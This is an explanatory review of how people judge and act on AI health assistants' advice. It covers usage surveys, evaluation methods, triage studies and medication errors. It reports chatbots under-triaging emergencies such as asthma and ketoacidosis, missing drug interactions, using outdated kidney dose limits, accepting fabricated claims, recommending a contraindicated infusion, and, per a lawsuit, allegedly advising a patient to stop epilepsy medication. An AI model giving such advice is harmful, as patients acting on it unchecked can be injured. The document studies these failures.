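# Credibility of AI health assistants: how people judge their advice, why they act on it unchecked, and the harm from medication errors

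## What AI health assistants are, who uses them, and what credibility means

An AI health assistant is any conversational system that people ask about their health, such as a general chatbot like ChatGPT, a voice assistant, or a product marketed for medical questions. Many people ask about medicines, including which painkiller to take, how much of it a child can have, whether two tablets can be taken together, and whether to stop a prescription that makes them queasy. Researchers study whether the replies are correct and safe, and also whether people believe them and act on them. Belief matters because a correct reply only helps if someone believes it, while people who believe a wrong one can take medicines they already have at home without anyone checking the advice, and may be physically harmed within hours.

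### The kinds of assistant

Symptom checkers, which became common on the web in the 2000s, take the user through a series of questions and return a list of possible causes. Many also recommend what to do next, called a disposition, which can range from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In the classic design, developers write the questions and advice in advance, so the set of possible results is finite and a clinician can review it.

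Voice assistants reached the mass market when Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. The early versions turned speech into text, matched the text to a type of request, and read out a stored answer or a passage from a web page. If the software transcribed the wrong drug name, its answer was about the wrong drug. Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around the technology behind chatbots, so voice assistants and chatbots are merging.

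General chatbots arrived with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, and its main rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment of a word and write replies one fragment at a time. Developers tune the models further to produce replies that people rate highly, and many chatbots can search the web first, but none of these steps guarantees that a sentence matches the drug label. The models reproduce patterns of medical writing from their training text, so a reply reads just as smoothly when the dose is wrong.

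In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above ordinary search results for US users, which brought language models to people who had never opened a chatbot. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and noted that many of them may be reading AI output they didn't seek out. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, a Gallup survey from late 2025, Raynes and Maese found that 61% of recent users of AI for health had used general chatbots and 55% had used AI inside a web search.

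The newest products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and Microsoft's Copilot Health, both from early 2026, connect to a user's medical records. This could help with questions about medicines, because a record may list a prescription that the user forgets to mention. KFF found that 41% of adults who had used AI for health, or 13% of all US adults, had uploaded personal medical information themselves, such as test results or doctor's notes. Most adults (77%) worry about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools.

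### Who asks, and what about

About a third of American adults use AI for health. KFF polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had done so in the past year; 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, which found that 34% ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. The two-point difference is not evidence that use grew between March and June, because the questions differ and KFF's margin of error alone is three points.

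KFF (2026) repeated an earlier question in a second poll, in May, and found that 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Part of that rise comes from more people using chatbots at all. The share of adults who had ever used one rose from 33% to 49% over roughly the same period, according to Pew figures that Guskin and Schreier (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Doctors and other professionals are still a far more common source, and 80% of adults had asked one about their health in the past year.

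Use of chatbots for health falls steeply with age. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use them this way, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 49, 32% of those aged 50 to 64, and 17% of those 65 and over. Use rises with education and income, and the share is 28% among lower-income adults and 48% among upper-income adults. But among users, the poorest are the most likely to turn to AI because they can't see a doctor. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning above $180,000. Younger users also cite lack of access more often. Among KFF's users, 38% of those under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Whatever their age or income, most users mainly want a quick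 answer.

In both the KFF and Pew surveys, people most often ask about symptoms, and about a quarter of all adults do so. It is harder to tell how many ask about medicines. PBS News' *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) gives a typical example in Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and consults ChatGPT, rather than a doctor, when a symptom appears. Her questions could be counted under symptoms, side effects or treatments. The Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports a Harris poll with the highest overall share of users, nearly twice what KFF and Pew found. Because that share is so high, and because the publisher of the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, has its own AI search tool to promote, the poll's figure for medicines deserves some caution.

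| Survey | Whom the percentage covers | Category nearest to medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | All US adults | Information about treatments | 22% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | All US adults | Understanding and comparing treatment options (physical health) | 19% |
| Merck Manuals, April 2026 | Americans in the poll | Side effects or dosage | 26% |
| Raynes and Maese, October–December 2025 | Adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Side effects | 46% |

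Around one in five American adults appears to have asked AI about some kind of treatment. The share who have asked about medicines could be lower, because "treatment" also includes surgery and physiotherapy, or higher, because people like Davis may think of their question as one about symptoms. None of the four categories separates out the riskiest questions, which are about how much medicine to take and whether to stop taking it.

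### Medicines and how they go wrong

A person on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might wake with a headache and find ibuprofen in the cupboard. The NHS, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, tells patients not to take ibuprofen or aspirin with warfarin unless a doctor agrees, because both raise the chance of bleeding. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is the safer choice at the lowest dose that works, though taking more than two grams a day for more than a few days may also slow clotting.

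This is an interaction, in which one substance changes the effect or the risk of another. The second substance need not be a prescription drug. The NHS lists a gel for thrush among the things that can affect warfarin, and it warns against the herbal remedy St John's wort. People on a blood thinner double their risk of an internal bleed if they take an NSAID, the class of painkiller that includes ibuprofen, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers*. The figure comes from *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), which used records of 51,794 Danish patients who had started blood thinners after a clot in a vein. The study adjusted for other differences between patients, but it was observational, and people who take painkillers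 may be sicker in ways the records don't show.

A contraindication is a condition or circumstance that makes a medicine unsafe for a particular person. The MedlinePlus entry *Contraindication* distinguishes absolute from relative ones. Pregnancy is an absolute contraindication for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, so nobody who is pregnant should take it. Taking warfarin is a relative contraindication for aspirin. The usual advice is to avoid the combination, but a doctor who knows the patient may prescribe both if the benefit outweighs the risk.

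A medication error is a preventable mistake in choosing, dosing, combining, taking or stopping a medicine. The standard definition, in *About Medication Errors* from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), covers "any preventable event that may cause or lead to inappropriate medication use". It applies to patients at home as much as to nurses and pharmacists. Because of the word "may", the definition includes mistakes that do no harm, so someone on warfarin who takes an ibuprofen without asking has made an error even if they do not bleed. An adverse drug event is actual harm from a medicine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts side effects and allergic reactions as adverse drug events, so a person can have one after doing everything right.

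Medicines were already harming people on a large scale before anyone asked a chatbot about them. The official US figure, from the CDC's *Medication Safety Basics* (2024), is more than 1.5 million emergency department visits a year for adverse drug events, with almost 500,000 people needing a hospital stay. Blood thinners account for about 21% of the visits, or over 300,000 a year, and diabetes drugs such as insulin account for another 14%. The total is a poor count of medication errors because it includes reactions that nobody could have prevented and leaves out everyone who never reached an emergency department. Still, any harm from AI would have to be detected against this background, and a few thousand extra cases would be very hard to see.

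Adults aged 65 and over make more than 600,000 of those visits, and they are also the age group least likely to ask a chatbot about health. Their low use may protect them, but that protection may be weakening. In *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, NORC found the biggest increases in use among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older.

### Credibility and the qualities of an answer

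Credibility is how believable the user finds an answer. It varies from reader to reader while the text stays the same. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information; among people who had not, 18% did. Both groups had much the same products in mind. (The gap does not show that use breeds trust, since people who trust a tool are likelier to pick it up in the first place.)

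Accuracy, completeness and consistency are properties of the answer, so a pharmacist can check them without asking the user anything. If the person with the headache asks an assistant what to take, without mentioning warfarin, it might recommend ibuprofen at the correct adult dose. Every statement in the reply may be accurate, but the reply is incomplete because it neither warns about blood thinners nor asks about other medicines. A user who does not already know about the interaction cannot notice this omission. Inconsistency is even harder to notice. If the assistant recommends ibuprofen on Monday and warns against it on Tuesday because the question was worded differently, someone who asked only on Monday has no reason to suspect a problem.

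For the same reason, good reviews from users are evidence of credibility but only weak evidence of accuracy. Of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 5% called it unhelpful. Americans are less sure of their ability to judge accuracy. In an earlier Pew Research Center (2026) survey, half said they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate, and in KFF's May poll, 44% of adults lacked confidence that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

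In *Critical information quality dimensions of conversational agents for healthcare*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reviewed 45 earlier studies and identified seventeen dimensions of information quality, including clarity, timeliness, empathy and conciseness. They define accuracy as freedom from error, starting with the input, so a system that mishears the question is already inaccurate. Completeness means that the answer includes every necessary message in enough depth for the user's needs. Consistency means that the answer has no contradictions and its wording is steady. Safety with medicines requires a stricter consistency, where the same question brings the same advice even when it is repeated or reworded.

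Liu and colleagues' list treats part of that stricter requirement as a fault. Under "repetitiveness", it includes an agent that gives the exact same answer to the same question regardless of who asks or when. Both concerns are fair, because advice should differ between two people with the same headache and different prescriptions, but stay the same for one person who asks twice when nothing has changed.

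Liu and colleagues' trustworthiness dimension is the closest to credibility. It includes reliability, believability, lack of bias, supporting references and an authoritative presentation. These qualities mix the substance of an answer with its presentation. A reply can cite references, sound authoritative and still recommend the wrong painkiller, so credibility is worth separating from the rest.

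Liu and colleagues also asked 231 people in China to rate how much each dimension mattered, on a scale from 1 to 5. Understandability had the highest mean, at 4.10, followed by trustworthiness at 4.08. Accuracy ranked below five other dimensions at 4.00, but the gap from the top was only a tenth of a point and answers varied widely around each mean, so the ranking doesn't show that people care little about accuracy. The sample was also young, with 87% under 40, and the survey ran in October and November 2022, so respondents were thinking of tools older than ChatGPT. The 96 people who had used a health agent rated completeness highest, at 4.32, while the 135 who had not gave it 3.88 and rated understandability highest. This was the largest difference between the two groups on any dimension. Liu and colleagues leave the reason open, but one plausible explanation is that people who use these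 systems find out how much the answers leave out.

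## How accurate, complete and consistent the answers are

Users often can't spot omissions, so measuring accuracy and completeness takes someone who knows what a good answer contains, in practice a doctor. Doctors either grade the replies one by one or decide beforehand what a reply should contain. The choice of method greatly affects the result. In one set of tests on the same four emergency cases, six models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers under one format and 50% under another.

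### How researchers score an answer

The simplest method is expert rating, in which researchers type in questions, save the replies and ask specialists to grade them. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, five emergency physicians graded the answers that four free chatbots gave in November 2023 to ten questions about emergency care. They marked the answers separately on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, completeness and the presence of dangerous information. Experts can catch a danger that nobody anticipated, but their time is expensive, so many studies cover only a few dozen answers. When experts rate potential harm, they are also predicting what somebody would do with the advice, because nobody in such a study acts on it.

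OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades replies with a checklist instead of an overall impression. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own grading criteria, which 262 physicians helped write. A reply might earn points for telling the user to seek emergency care, or lose points for giving a wrong dose. A language model checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%, while GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT, scored 32%.

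HealthBench measures completeness better than most tests because many of its criteria cover what a reply should include. A reply loses points even for leaving out something useful but inessential, and several small omissions can lower the score as much as one dangerous one, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. It also matters that OpenAI built the test and sells some of the products the test ranks, and that any company can tune a model towards a public checklist.

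For questions about urgency, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are short invented cases. Doctors agree in advance on the right disposition, and the researchers count how often the assistant picks it. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. The weakness is that whoever writes a vignette has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, note that vignettes can contain exact symptom durations and a count of inhaler uses, which no patient reports so precisely.

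Researchers test consistency by asking a system the same question several times in fresh conversations, or by rewording it while keeping the facts the same, and comparing the replies. If two replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if no one knows which. Consistent replies can still be wrong, because a system could give the same wrong dose every time.

### Questions that push towards a wrong answer

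In April 2026 many news outlets reported that chatbots get half of health questions wrong. The figure comes from an audit in the journal BMJ Open by Nicholas Tiller, of the Lundquist Institute for Biomedical Innovation in California, and colleagues. In February 2025 they put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok, ten on each of five topics, and two experts per topic rated the 250 answers. They judged 49.6% of them problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly so. (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) has one in five of the *wrong* answers being dangerous, but the highly problematic fifth is a share of all 250.)

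BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to a treatment that may not work, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. This covers answers that could lead someone to waste money on a useless supplement as well as answers that could lead someone to give up chemotherapy. The raters also looked for false balance, where an answer presents a settled question as an open debate, as Grok did with COVID-19 vaccines. The 49.6% is therefore the share of answers rated problematic, not the rate of false statements or injuries.

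The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The audit doesn't establish why, but one reason may be that health agencies publish a great deal about vaccines and cancer, while much of the online material about supplements and stem-cell clinics is there to sell them. The audit did not cover everyday questions about medicines. The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, though Grok gave highly problematic answers more often than chance would predict and Gemini gave the fewest.

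Of the 49 highly problematic replies, 40 were to open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, and 9 were to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include bad advice, and people at home often ask for one ("what can I take for...").

Tiller's team also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice. One question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that the benefits exist. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. They didn't test a matching set of neutral questions, so the size of any overstatement is unknown. But people do ask leading questions, and chatbots often accept the assumptions in them. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a January 2026 study in which researchers gave chatbots fabricated medical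 claims. The most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of the claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half.

The bigger problem with the 49.6% figure is its age. The audit was already fourteen months old when it appeared, and the companies have replaced those models several times since. A study by Draelos and colleagues, which used real requests for medical advice, has the same problem, as one of the models it tested was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers in that study ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and that between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe.

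Newer models look better on ordinary questions, although the tests are small. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* compared ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity on eleven questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18%), all from Copilot and Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. Eleven questions are too few to show that ChatGPT and Perplexity rarely make errors, because a chatbot that makes an error in 24% of its answers would still get through all eleven without one about 5% of the time. The fall from 49.6% to 18% doesn't measure progress either, because the wrist questions, unlike the earlier ones, weren't designed to mislead.

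Human answers contain errors too, and they are not always better than a chatbot's. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared experts with chatbots from the era of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about weight-loss surgery. Raters marked 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, against 5.4% of the chatbots'. They counted answers that lacked key information as incorrect, which may have favoured the chatbots because they tend to write at length. But they also found 9.8% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, against under 3% of the chatbots'.

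### Deciding how urgent a problem is

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, were testing ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, with one version of each scenario giving test results and vital signs and the other giving only symptoms and history. Three physicians decided whether the correct advice for each was to monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The team varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message contained a remark that could steer the judgement, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care. They tested 16 variants of each vignette and collected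 960 answers.

Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer for whether and how soon the patient should seek care. On these, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time when the patient should see one within two days. It did much worse at the extremes, where it was right 35% of the time for patients who could stay at home and 48% of the time for emergencies. The last figure led to reports that it misses 52% of emergencies.

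That 52% comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers, 28 of them about the asthma attack. In four classic emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it missed none in 128 answers. The study therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. But in January 2026 it repeatedly told a person with a serious asthma attack to see a doctor in the next day or two. While explaining one of those answers, it called the attack "unstable" and said it "needs prompt treatment".

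Errors of too much caution were more common and less dangerous. ChatGPT Health told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and 95% when the message contained no test results. Some of this caution is easy to defend. In one scenario, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and the physicians' answer was to monitor it at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 answers, and all 31 counted as errors.

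OpenAI objected to the method. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. The company also said it updates the model continuously, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. The prompt supports the first objection, because it required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first.

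Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much these instructions matter. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the medical facts fixed and changed either the wording of the message or the form of the answer.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable disposition, all 60 vignettes | Not urgent enough, four emergency vignettes |
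|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but the emergency figure triples. The free-text answers explain why. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models then converted each answer into a letter according to its main recommendation, and "be seen today" became "within 24 to 48 hours". Every under-triaged free-text answer on these vignettes followed this pattern. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers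 made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question.

That is only partly reassuring about the models. A physician rated 20 of 23 audited answers safe, but that is a small sample. Under every format, most answers rated the symptoms-only asthma case as less than an emergency, although the physician doubted that it needed an emergency department at all. A conditional plan also protects only patients who can carry it out, and someone with no ketone strips at home has to read to the last clause to find out what to do. Because each format produced a new set of answers, the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Fraile Navarro's team argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but withdrew the claim after these results.

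The field lacks a test in which the assistant can ask its questions and receive scripted replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment, including in their own work.

### What the strongest systems can do

Studies in 2025 commonly found that models performed poorly when they had little information. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a study in JAMA Network Open in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 29 cases to 21 models during that year. The models were wrong 80% of the time early in a case, when they had little more than the patient's age, sex and complaint, but did well once they had fuller results. The researchers attributed the early errors to language models' tendency to "collapse prematurely into single answers", whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

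By October 2026, an AI system had outscored doctors at gathering information and reaching a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors. They start with a few facts, ask questions, order tests, debate the possible causes and then commit to a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials and 22% for those without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

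The Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the physicians were at a disadvantage on the hard cases, which in a hospital would usually go to specialists or a team. It also reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, with Microsoft's panel design adding to it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Ordinary users may get some of the same benefit from a chatbot that runs on one of the better models.

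The result is about diagnosis, though. The simulation answered every question the system asked, but a person at home may not know their potassium level or the name of the tablet they took last night. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to find out.

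Several well-known accuracy and error figures are out of date for current systems: the BMJ Open audit's 49.6% and 19.6%, the 5% to 13% of unsafe answers in the GPT-4o era, the 80% failure rate early in a case, and GPT-4o's 32% on HealthBench. The 52% for ChatGPT Health comes from two scenarios and a January 2026 version that ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini. No equally large test of everyday health questions has replaced these figures. Newer results point to fewer errors but don't provide a single rate for assistants in late 2026.

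A chatbot that diagnoses well can still give an incomplete plan. In October 2026, *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* compared chatbots with pharmacists on intravenous feeding for critically ill adults. This is a task for professionals and much harder than most questions the public asks. The chatbots generally did better on energy and protein than on electrolytes and micronutrients. Every plan had at least one significant safety problem, nearly a quarter had a critical one, and only about a tenth were acceptable without changes.

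### Long answers and repeated questions

A plan with many parts can fail even when each part is very reliable. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, and each has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are correct is

0.98 × 0.98 × ... × 0.98 = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A study could report a 2% error rate for a system if it counts incorrect statements, but 18% for the same system if it counts answers that contain at least one error.

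If a system is right 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it answers the same question correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Assuming independence is a simplification in both cases, because errors tend to occur together. For example, if an assistant mistakes a question about a toddler for one about an adult, most of its answer will be wrong. For ten statements that are each 98% likely to be right, the true share of answers without errors must lie between 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same answer, and 98%, if all ten statements are always right or wrong together.

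The gap is wider for repeated questions. A system could average 90% by always answering nine questions in ten correctly and always getting the tenth wrong. It would then be right five times in a row on 90% of questions, rather than the 59% expected if its errors were random. This matters to a worried user who asks again to make sure. A second attempt may expose a random error, but a systematic error will recur, and the consistency makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

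AI models can leave out relevant information and give different answers to the same question. *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models*, from September 2026, put the same questions from a recreational marathon runner to five models, ten times each. When asked about supplements, GPT-5.3 Instant discussed caffeine, nitrate and beta-alanine in all ten answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, covered caffeine every time, but nitrate in only five answers and iron in seven. It mentioned RED-S in five of the ten answers, so a runner who asked once might not have been told about this condition, in which athletes damage their health by eating too little for their training. Checking only the accuracy of the answers would not have revealed these differences.

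Small changes to a message can also alter the advice. In the ChatGPT Health study's borderline vignettes, where either of two triage recommendations was acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 3% of answers without a steering remark and in 13% with one. The team found no significant effect of race or gender, though the study was too small to rule one out.

The largest change was in how often a banner appeared directing people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. In a scenario where the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when the team added laboratory values and vital signs. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios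 than when someone described how they meant to hurt themselves.

An average score can hide failures like this one. HealthBench has a better measure for them, which takes several replies to the same conversation and counts only the worst. This matters because most people ask once and may get the worst reply.

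## How assistants get medicines wrong

An assistant can give incorrect information about a medicine, such as an outdated dose limit. It can also leave out an important warning, or give correct information that doesn't suit the patient because it never asked who would take the medicine. Better knowledge of pharmacology would prevent only some of these errors, since models sometimes repeat a user's mistake about a drug even though they give the right answer when asked directly.

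### Wrong doses

Doses for children usually depend on weight, and with a liquid medicine the volume also depends on the strength. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and the intended dose of paracetamol is 15 mg for each kilogram. The child needs

12 kg × 15 mg/kg = 180 mg.

One syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml, or 24 mg per ml, so a 180 mg dose is 180 ÷ 24 = 7.5 ml. A stronger syrup contains 250 mg in every 5 ml, or 50 mg per ml. If the assistant calculates the volume for the weaker syrup but the parent has the stronger one, 7.5 ml delivers 375 mg (about 31 mg/kg), more than twice the intended dose.

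| Strength the answer assumes | Strength of the syrup at home | Volume given | Paracetamol | Dose per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mg per 5 ml | 120 mg per 5 ml | 7.5 ml | 180 mg | 15 mg |
| 120 mg per 5 ml | 250 mg per 5 ml | 7.5 ml | 375 mg | 31 mg |
| 250 mg per 5 ml | 250 mg per 5 ml | 3.6 ml | 180 mg | 15 mg |
| 250 mg per 5 ml | 120 mg per 5 ml | 3.6 ml | 86 mg | 7 mg |

The assistant should have asked what strength the label gives. Asking for the child's weight would not reveal this error, though it makes an assistant look careful. A wrong guess about weight would also be less harmful here. If the assistant assumed the child weighed 15 kg, it would recommend 225 mg, which is 25% too much, while the mix-up between syrups roughly doubles the dose for a child of any weight. The parent also repeats the error with every dose, so four doses come to 1,500 mg instead of 720 mg.

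An assistant could avoid the assumption by giving the dose only in milligrams, but then a tired parent has to do the conversion. It would be safer to give both and tie the volume to a particular strength, as in "7.5 ml, if the label says 120 mg per 5 ml". (These numbers illustrate the arithmetic, and a parent should follow the instructions that come with the medicine.)

박 (2026), in *해열제 복용법 틀리고 추가 노출 권하고...생성형AI 위험제보 376건*, reports that an AI assistant gave wrong instructions for giving fever medicine to a sick child. The case was among 376 reports that a South Korean telecommunications association received between July and October 2026, after inviting the public to report dangerous AI output. The reports covered subjects from sexual images to misinformation. 박 doesn't give the dose or name the assistant, so the case shows that the error happens but not how large it was or how often it occurs.

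The association's expert panel recommended that assistants do more to check a medicine's ingredient before answering. This would catch a different mistake from the one with the syrups. Fever medicines can contain paracetamol or ibuprofen, which have different doses. Cold remedies may contain paracetamol too, so a parent who gives one alongside a paracetamol fever medicine can give too much paracetamol, even if the dose of each product is correct.

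*Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a December 2025 test on Thai drug questions, also found that all three chatbots did poorly on treating children and on which forms of a medicine are available, such as a tablet or a syrup. ChatGPT answered every question about side effects and general product information correctly. Each category had only four questions, too few to estimate an error rate, but a chatbot that can't reliably identify which syrups are available is poorly equipped to convert a dose from milligrams to millilitres.

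### Missed interactions and contraindications

The best-known study of ordinary drug questions dates from the first months of AI search. Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, chose ten questions that patients often ask and put them to Microsoft's Bing Copilot about each of the 50 drugs most prescribed to US outpatients. They collected the 500 answers in April 2023. They then split each answer into separate statements and compared them with the patient information on Drugs.com, a drug reference site. For each answer,

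completeness = matching statements ÷ statements in the reference.

A statement matched if it covered the same topic as one in the reference, even if what Copilot said was wrong. The accuracy score measured how closely the matching statements agreed with the reference. Neither score counted claims that had no counterpart on Drugs.com.

The average answer was 77% complete and 89% accurate. The median was 100% on both measures, but at least a quarter of the answers covered half or less of the reference information. About a quarter (126 of 484) disagreed with the reference somewhere. Copilot's least complete answers, averaging 23% completeness, were to the question "What do I have to consider when taking the drug?", as worded in BMJ Group's *Don’t rely on AI chatbots for accurate, safe drug information, patients warned*. The answer to this question is a natural place to look for warnings, and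 a patient who didn't know about a risk would have to ask something this general.

Copilot sometimes failed to answer questions about interactions properly. When asked whether a drug interacted with other drugs, it once said yes but then listed diseases. A patient looking for the name of another tablet would not have found it, and might have assumed the two were safe to take together. Copilot also said that albuterol, an asthma drug, did not interact with alcohol, but then warned that combining the two could affect the heart and circulation.

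Answers about whether people with kidney failure could take a drug were the least accurate, at 73% on average. For metformin, a diabetes drug, Copilot used outdated kidney function limits for lowering the dose or avoiding the drug. For hydrochlorothiazide, which makes the body pass more water, it discussed using the drug to treat kidney failure but not whether people with kidney failure could take it. Copilot made these errors even though the site it cited most, with about a quarter of all its citations, was Drugs.com, which Andrikyan and colleagues used as their reference.

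Seven experts in medication safety rated 20 of the study's 500 answers for the harm that could follow if a patient acted on them, and 22% of the ratings were for severe harm or death. That rate does not apply to all 500 answers, because the researchers picked those 20 for being inaccurate, incomplete or potentially dangerous. The experts also disagreed considerably with one another, and they rated harm as highly likely in only 3% of their judgements.

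Microsoft has replaced the underlying models since 2023, but Andrikyan and colleagues argue that the risks remain because language models still generate text by chance. That explains why errors are possible but not how often they occur, and the 2023 percentages can't be treated as current rates. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* later tested Copilot and Gemini on cancer drugs that patients take by mouth, including recently approved ones. Both chatbots gave highly accurate answers, but the answers were only moderately complete and hard to read. The drugs and questions differ from those in the first study, so comparing the two doesn't measure progress, but omissions seem to have been the more persistent problem.

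In a newer example, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a doctor asks about a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction, even though the reaction described in the question was a contraindication.

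Gemini noted the earlier reaction, and its plan included warning her of a high risk of a worse one. It gave her wishes and the lack of alternatives as reasons to proceed. An assistant can therefore list a contraindication correctly and still fail to act on it, and a test of drug knowledge alone would not detect this failure.

### Unsafe advice about stopping

Some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly. Stopping an epilepsy drug suddenly, for example, can bring on the seizures it was preventing. *챗GPT 조언에…뇌전증약 끊은 30대 중국인 사망* (이, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a woman who died after she stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. The family blames ChatGPT's advice.

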